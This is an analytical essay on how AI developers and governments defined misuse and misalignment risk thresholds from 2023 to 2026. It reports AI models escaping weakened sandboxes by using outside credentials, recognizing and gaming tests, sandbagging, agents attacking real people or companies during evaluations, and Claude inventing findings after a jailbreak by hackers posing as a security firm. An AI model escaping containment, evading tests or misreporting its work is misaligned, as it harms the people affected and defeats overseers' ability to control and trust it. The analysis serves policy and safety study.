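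Anthropic's first policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger protections. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this trigger to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more tests. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that the abilities it had first described didn't call for ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also introduced a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. If a model crossed one level of this threshold, AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. By 2025, the policy therefore covered misalignment, but as something to deal with once AI could do research.

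It seems to have received its own threshold in the February 2026 rewrite, because Anthropic's changelog lists no later addition. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, as well as some ability to pursue goals on their own and to use subterfuge. Anthropic was thinking mainly of models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

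OpenAI made its treatment of misalignment more specific but gave it less weight. In April 2025 it dropped "model autonomy" from the risks it tracks and created a second tier, "Research Categories", for areas it said could pose severe risks but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. These included sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication. OpenAI said it was still working on threat models and tests for them. It later wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. That document includes loss of control among its main risks, but the older framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

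### An attacker, a score and a filter

A company can define a misuse threshold by describing a potential attacker. Anthropic's policy describes two. One is a person with an undergraduate science degree. The other is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs that lacks only a world-class specialist, of whom there may be a few hundred. Knowing who the attacker is and what he lacks lets testers recruit similar people for an uplift trial.

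The company can then install a filter and measure how well it works. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. Anthropic pays hundreds of outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding at least as many serious weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters as all those outsiders combined. It built an automated system to do this, compared the results with those of bug bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met in October.

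Anthropic can also measure how much the filter restricts legitimate research. Fable 5.2, the public version of its strongest model in November 2026, blocks most biology research tasks, including legitimate ones. In early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic believed that the protection was just as strong. These measurements are inexact, but a manager can use them to set a target and check whether the team has reached it.

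Alignment has no such answer key. Shevlane and colleagues mention a language model that responds that it has no objection to being shut down. That response may have little to do with what the model would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown. The tester would have to cover a huge range of situations, many of which nobody has thought of yet. If developers train a model on the tests, it may learn only to pass them, much as Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only during testing.

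A model that can recognize a test makes this much worse. Suppose that a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes. A misaligned one passes only if it recognizes the test, which it does with probability r, independently each time. After the model has passed n tests,

P(misaligned) = 0.1rⁿ / (0.1rⁿ + 0.9).

If r is 0.5, ten passes lower the probability from 10% to about 0.01%. If r is 1, the probability stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. The tester doesn't know r, which probably rises as models improve.

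Anthropic's results from November 2026 show how hard this is in practice. It tested Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser filters, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). In most scenarios, the model could solve the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop could reflect a real improvement, a better ability to notice tests, or both. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic conceded that this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict.

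A model could also deliberately fail a misuse test, such as a biology exam. But testers know the right answers, so they can train a copy of the model to give them and see how high it scores. To do the same for a model's goals, they would need to know what it does when it believes nobody is watching.

Companies would probably have set misuse thresholds first even if they had perfect tests of alignment, because models seem able to help an attacker well before they could take over by themselves. Misuse risk was also easier to measure than alignment, which put misuse thresholds further ahead.

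### Anthropic can't rule it out

In October 2024, before any of its models needed them, Anthropic described the four layers of protection it planned for ASL-3. The plan is on its page of policy updates (Anthropic 2026). First, Anthropic would set each user group's level of access, so that a vetted biologist could do things an anonymous customer couldn't. Second, classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognize harmful content, would check each request and each answer as the model wrote it, and stop the answer partway if necessary. Third, a slower system would review conversations afterward, using an inexpensive model to scan everything and a stronger one to examine anything that seemed suspicious. Fourth, a team would respond quickly to any new jailbreak.

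Under ASL-2, the standard Anthropic applied at the time, the company trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, didn't require ASL-3, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the measures in place anyway because it expected that one of its next models might require them.

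That model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's uplift trials pointed to a bigger effect than before, but they didn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic activated the stronger protections on May 22, 2025, although it stated that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

Anthropic applied the stronger standard to Opus 4 because its rule required that standard not only if a model reached a threshold, but also if Anthropic hadn't established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Proving that Opus 4 was dangerous would have taken a large trial with a clear result, and as the uplift trials show, small studies rarely produce one. Since the rule instead required Anthropic to show that the model was *not* dangerous, the same uncertainty became a reason for more protection.

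The logic is that of insurance. Let q be the probability that the model really is above the threshold, H the expected harm from releasing such a model without the protections, and C the cost of the protections. Assuming that they work, they are worth having when

q × H > C, or q > C / H.

If the harm would be a hundred times as large as the burden of a precaution, a 1% chance of that harm is enough to justify the precaution. Anthropic also had safeguards that would plausibly help. It released Claude Opus 4 with real-time classifiers, stronger offline ones to catch jailbreaks, and exemptions for approved users. Its main worry was a "universal" jailbreak, a single technique that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the ordinary ASL-2 standard, so it did not apply the stricter standard to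 every new model.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had changed the security half of the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. That is a fair argument about probabilities, but the change is less reassuring as an example of how a threshold works, because the company narrowed a requirement just before it had to meet it, and no outsider had to approve the change.

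OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards before a model rated "High" is released. It too called the decision a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

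Anthropic made a comparable decision about misalignment in February 2026, nine months after its decision on biological weapons. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because it again couldn't be sure, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its developer's work. This decision produced an argument instead of a safeguard like the filter used for biological weapons. Anthropic had monitoring in place, but nothing it could switch on to make a model's goals safe.

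### Version 3 and its ratings

Two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Until then, it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the entire industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

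Anthropic justified this as a collective action problem. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to study the best models. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promises to match its competitors if all of them have strong protections. The argument about pace is reasonable, but every company in a race can make it. Such a clear lead may also be rare, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart, as Amodei noted according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

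Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included the new policy in a list of complaints because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Zvi's October 2026 blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but the old policy was closer to a rule. Later in 2026, the company chose to delay the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January to raise its security and alignment standards.

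In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its deployed models, and a list of safety goals it grades itself against. It no longer specifies fixed lists of controls for future models, and instead says a developer should make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. This suits misalignment better, since nobody knows which controls would be enough, but it also makes it easier for a company to persuade itself that the risk is low.

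Anthropic has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to making novel weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing what people can do with the model to what they could do with only the best AI of 2023, so the baseline stays the same when a stronger model comes out.

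On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated each danger separately. It found that the model had CB-1 capabilities, which had only been suspected of Opus 4. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2. The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the increase to its greater uncertainty after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. No planned test of the model's goals had reached a limit.

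Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases a "low" rating on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Some of the supporting claims are no stronger than "somewhat unlikely". One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which would provide little assurance if Claude were misaligned.

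Mythos 5.2 received the same ratings in November: no CB-2, and a "low" risk from misalignment. Yet the evidence on CB-2 shows that even misuse thresholds depend on judgment. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but rightly complained that Anthropic had never said what score *would* have crossed the line, since a score can't serve as a threshold unless the cutoff is set in advance. He thought the company collects a great deal of data and then goes by "vibes".

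The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had crossed a different threshold, the one for automated research and development (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). This threshold covers both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic fears that AI that speeds up AI research would bring on all the other dangers very quickly, and its recommendations for this stage address hostile users, disloyal employees and models with dangerous goals.

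The threshold requires AI progress to become twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation. Progress compounds, so if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic adjusted the definition in April and July 2026 and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the confidential version of the August report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July.

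In November Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed in current ones. It was evaluating what steps should follow. On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, stated that the company had activated part of its policy but did not specify which part. Using forecasts lets a company decide before it has test results, which helps when a danger could grow quickly. Such a decision is also much harder for an outsider to check, and Anthropic kept some of the forecasts secret.

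### Did the companies choose what was easy to measure?

Companies have acknowledged to some extent that they favor risks they can measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that it be measurable. A plausible, severe and irreversible danger could therefore be left off the list because nobody had a good test for it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields from energy to weapons, but the company evaluates only AI research for now, partly because it is "more tractable to assess".

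Requiring measurable thresholds is defensible, because a threshold that no one can measure either never triggers anything or triggers whenever someone in charge feels nervous. OpenAI also applied its criteria to misuse, moving nuclear and radiological weapons to the second tier with sandbagging and removing persuasion from the framework. These results would be strange if the criteria had been designed to favor misuse. Some experts praised the new version for its clearer categories, but Fortune found others who were worried by it.

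The requirement that a risk be measurable is most dangerous when a model might hide what it can do. The better a model is at sandbagging, the less its developers can measure, and so the weaker the case for tracking sandbagging becomes. The requirement works well for viruses and bombs because they don't behave differently when someone examines them.

The difficulty of measuring goals also explains less than it seems to, because the companies didn't need to measure them. Under the rule Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023, a developer would assume that a capable model might be misaligned and protect against that, just as it assumes, without testing for it, that some of its users are terrorists. It would then need to measure only what the model can do and what it has access to. Anthropic eventually wrote its misalignment threshold in roughly this way, around access, autonomy and the ability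 to deceive, and it could have done so earlier.

In 2023 companies had a good reason not to hurry to measure the risk of models causing harm on their own. The models of the time failed the tests for autonomy, and few had access to anything important. That reason was much weaker by 2025, when companies were using models to write much of their own software. OpenAI connected this risk with misuse in August 2026, after one of its upcoming models had come close to its highest cyber threshold and its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these events had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The original frameworks had put their main checkpoint just before release, which makes sense for stopping hostile customers but is too late if a model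 can do harm during training.

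## Why did governments take up weapons and cyber attack?

Governments began writing their own definitions of severe AI risk in the autumn of 2023, weeks after Anthropic published its first safety policy. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Much of it dealt with everyday concerns such as fraud, discrimination, jobs and privacy, but it also placed special duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models".

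Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the official text, such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks;
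- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do these things, even if its developer had added safeguards. In notes on the order written for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre pointed out that removing such safeguards often takes only a few hundred dollars of further training.

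Developers had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-teaming. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on red-teaming, developers had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, use software to influence events, or replicate itself. The reports therefore covered loss of control, as the definition did.

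But more of the practical work was on misuse. Biden told the Department of Commerce to start an initiative on testing for harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". He told the Department of Energy to build tools that could detect nuclear, chemical, biological and other threats. The order's instructions on building tests include no comparable project on deception or escape.

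### A lower threshold for biology

Biden's order also based its reporting requirement on the computing power used to train a model. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better criteria, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

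The order also required reports on any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. If a cluster of exactly that size could run at full speed, it would take

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days,

to reach the general threshold, and

10²³ / 10²⁰ = 10³ seconds, or about 17 minutes,

to reach the biological one.

The order doesn't explain the difference. The likely reason is that a specialized model can be dangerous without being large, as the 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model had suggested. The lower threshold for biology is the clearest sign in the order that officials were especially worried about it, since neither cyberattack nor loss of control got one.

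They were acting ahead of the evidence. Peppin and colleagues quote a January 2024 finding by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government advisory body, that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. The finding came less than three months after the order. But a duty to report is a fairly light burden, and the criticism applies less to the lower threshold than to the rest, since Peppin and colleagues recommended paying more attention to AI built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a whole.

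Some descriptions of the order covered only the misuse half of the definition. A letter on catastrophic risk from the Office of Senator Reed (2024), for example, said the order focused on CBRN and cyber risks. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### The sentence from Bletchley Park

Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warns of substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

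The declaration gives misuse and misalignment equal standing. The countries wrote that they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and "such risks" covers both kinds. But people already feared human attackers in those two fields, so a reader who had never thought about misaligned AI could take the sentence as a warning about hackers and terrorists. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that those at the summit had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

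The declaration had to leave room for different worries so that many governments could sign it. It also imposed no tests or penalties, so nobody had to decide how much effort each danger deserved. That decision fell largely to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up around the time of the summit.

### Britain changes "Safety" to "Security"

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought the name matched what the public expected of the institute, and cited 18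 months of rising AI capabilities relevant to national security.

The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle listed the institute's partners in defense and intelligence, including the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start.

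Critics saw a bigger change. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described the move as putting national security ahead of wider social harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the defense laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning toward using frontier AI in defense, and warned that such models have their own security weaknesses.

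These complaints had little to do with misalignment. The government explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of his department. But at the end of his letter he wrote that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore it.

The institute's later work supports him on this point. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the institute's first grant program under the new name, which offered researchers up to £200,000 each to protect critical industries, prevent misuse, and "ensure oversight and control" of highly capable systems. The institute also kept testing models' cyber abilities. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government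 changes*.

### Washington drops "safety" altogether

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025, and the announcement was much more hostile to the old approach. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would work on voluntary standards, represent American interests against foreign regulation, and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

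Loss of control wasn't on that list. The closest item was an instruction to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Testing a Chinese model for hidden behavior may involve some of the same methods as testing for misalignment, but Lutnick presented such behavior as a problem of foreign influence.

The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao of Harvard called Lutnick's statement "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised both that national security standards would no longer limit innovators and that their systems would have to meet those standards (Carvao, 2025). MacKenzie was more relaxed in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He said the old core mission continued under a new name, and credited support from both parties.

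MacKenzie was mostly right about the testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning models. Someone with that background is unlikely to have stopped thinking about misalignment because the center was renamed, though his presence doesn't show what the center tested.

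CAISI's influence was uncertain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that the White House removed the center's newly chosen director after four days and that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's.

In late September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes. By October the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

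Trump's main order on frontier models is narrower than Biden's. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, asks companies to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials decide which models qualify through classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. That somewhat overstates how much Biden's order did about alignment, but of the three examples in Biden's definition, only cyberattack determines whether a model falls under Trump's order.

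### Three legal definitions

Legislators in Europe, California and New York had to be more exact than the leaders at Bletchley Park. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the code names four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offense, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

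| Text | Words on misuse | Words on loss of control | Size of harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No fixed number | Voluntary; the duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | In force since January 1, 2026 |
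| New York's RAISE Act | Follows California | Follows California | Follows California | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

New York began with a different definition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered CBRN weapons and crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human intervention", but did not list escape from control separately. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and they amended it in 2026.

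All three texts now name loss of control, but they treat it differently. The European text describes it as people no longer being able to direct the model or shut it down. California's law counts an escape as catastrophic only if it could contribute to the same deaths or damage as a weapon. At least under this definition, a model that escaped its developer's control and then did nothing would concern a European regulator more than a Californian one.

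California's legislators partly closed the gap in another part of SB 53. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one has been hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

### Why misuse suited governments

Governments already had agencies that worked on weapons and hacking, but no comparable department had spent decades on AI systems that disobey. When Biden wanted tests for nuclear and biological dangers, he could turn to the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Kyle could have his institute work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Trump put the National Security Agency in charge of the classified cyber tests.

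Legal powers were also already in place. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defense. He based new checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. Officials' use of these agencies and powers is well documented. It is an inference that their availability led officials to prioritize misuse risks, since officials did not give it as a reason in any of the announcements.

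Governments may also have taken up misuse because it is easier to put into law, though this too is an inference. Legislators can measure its harm in deaths and dollars, and most of the acts involved are already crimes. Trump's 2026 order directs prosecutors to pursue AI-assisted cybercrime under existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The explanation is weakened by the fact that California put loss of control into law in nine words. The difficulty is in applying such a law, because an official has to decide whether a model was evading its developer, malfunctioning, or doing what a careless user had asked.

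The third advantage is political. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction can still believe that a terrorist might ask a chatbot for help. The best evidence for this is Lutnick's list. His department dropped the word "safety" and attacked the previous administration's approach, but kept cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons on the list. NIST did much the same with its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 organizations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST dropped "safety" from the name in May 2026 and made chemical and biological security one of six working groups.

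Lutnick's word "demonstrable" overstates the evidence, though. At the time, testers could show that a model answered virology questions or broke into a practice network, but not that it helped novices in a laboratory. Officials may have taken these risks seriously as much because they were familiar as because of the evidence.

Peppin and colleagues trace the policy interest in biology to a flurry of media reports, often featuring the heads of think tanks and AI companies. The timing is consistent with this, since Amodei warned the Senate three months before Biden's order, but it doesn't show that he or anyone else caused the order's focus. Officials who work on weapons would also have known that biology could be dangerous without hearing it from a company.

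### Human control returns to the top

Even governments that had stressed misuse still had some interest in keeping AI systems under control, which militaries have their own reasons to want. On June 5, 2026, three days after his cyber order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires the systems agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service.

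Britain went much further. On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI. He was responding to a letter from the AI Security Institute. Kyle had renamed the institute to emphasize weapons and crime, but it was now warning the prime minister mainly about loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

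Burnham proposed an international agreement with four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The first is that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong. The fourth ends with keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors". Washington was less receptive to international rules. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (AP, 2026) contrasted his warning with Trump's claim in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

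Burnham was still concerned about misuse. He told the committee that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack that forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline the week before. The government's latest budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defenses, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

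## How did cyber attack join biology as a leading concern?

Biological uplift trials cover only parts of an attack, such as a written plan or work with a harmless virus. Security researchers, by contrast, can build a copy of a company's network, tell a model to break in, and watch the whole attack. They can then reset the machines and repeat the test.

Real cyberattacks also happen every day and leave traces, such as log entries and altered files, that investigators can use to work out what the attackers did. Biological attacks are so rare that investigators have few to study. A model that finds a flaw in a program has also done much of the work of fixing it, while one that designs a virus would still have to design a vaccine separately.

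Even so, the evidence on cyber attack has gaps. Victims may never notice an intrusion, and a practice network is only a rough copy of a real one. The tests have also proved less contained than people assumed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents took action against real people, which was not part of their task.

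### GTG-1002

Brundage and colleagues forecast automated hacking in 2018. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had caught a group using Claude for hacking that was close to automated. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002.

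According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organizations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

If that percentage is a share of the labor, it matters a great deal. A team that does only a fraction (1 − a) of the work itself can run

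1 / (1 − a)

times as many operations with the same staff. That is five times as many if a is 80%, and ten times as many if it is 90%. Skilled labor has always limited how many organizations a group of hackers can attack at once, and the campaign suggests that this limit is weakening.

But it isn't clear that the percentage measures labor. It could be a share of the commands, in which case the people may have kept the few decisions that took real skill. Anthropic also reported that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. The hackers therefore had to check its work, which used up some of the time they had saved.

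Security researchers' more basic complaint was that Anthropic hadn't published the technical details, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that would let other defenders check the story or look for the same intruders. Nearly everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, whose product the group used and which also sells AI for cyber defense. The account is embarrassing enough to Anthropic that the company seems unlikely to have made it all up, but outsiders can't check the 80 to 90% figure.

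The campaign also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how well the same hackers would have done without Claude. State hackers could break into companies long before language models existed. The case is fairly good evidence that AI saves experts work, but it provides almost no evidence about what AI does for amateurs.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

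AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tracks how quickly this horizon has grown. In November 2025 the institute estimated that it was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d).

After a year, 16 minutes becomes about 45 minutes with a doubling time of 8 months, or more than an hour and a half with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it couldn't yet tell whether their results were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

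AISI may not be able to measure the full ability of Mythos Preview with this set of tasks, because a test can't show how good a model is once the model passes everything. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI had capped the amount of text it could process. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

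Despite these problems, the speed of the trend up to February 2026 is reasonably well established, though only for short, self-contained exercises. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's separate tests of software engineering.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

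A real attack involves many such tasks in a row, and an attacker who fails at one may get no further. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

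A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May. That may not be an improvement, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least this much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology (the computers that control industrial machinery), in 3 of 10 attempts. This was a clearer advance, because no model had completed it before.

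Both simulations were much easier than attacking a well-run company. The models started with access to the network and faced no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that it was unclear how it would do against well-defended ones.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports a test by Booz Allen, an American defense contractor, on a network that did have defenses. Booz Allen scored the models using the network's records rather than the models' own reports, to avoid counting invented findings. Without supporting software, only Claude Mythos reached the end. According to the headline, the ranking no longer held once a cheap piece of software was added. If so, a model's rank in a test without such software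 is a poor guide to what an attacker with ordinary tools could do with it.

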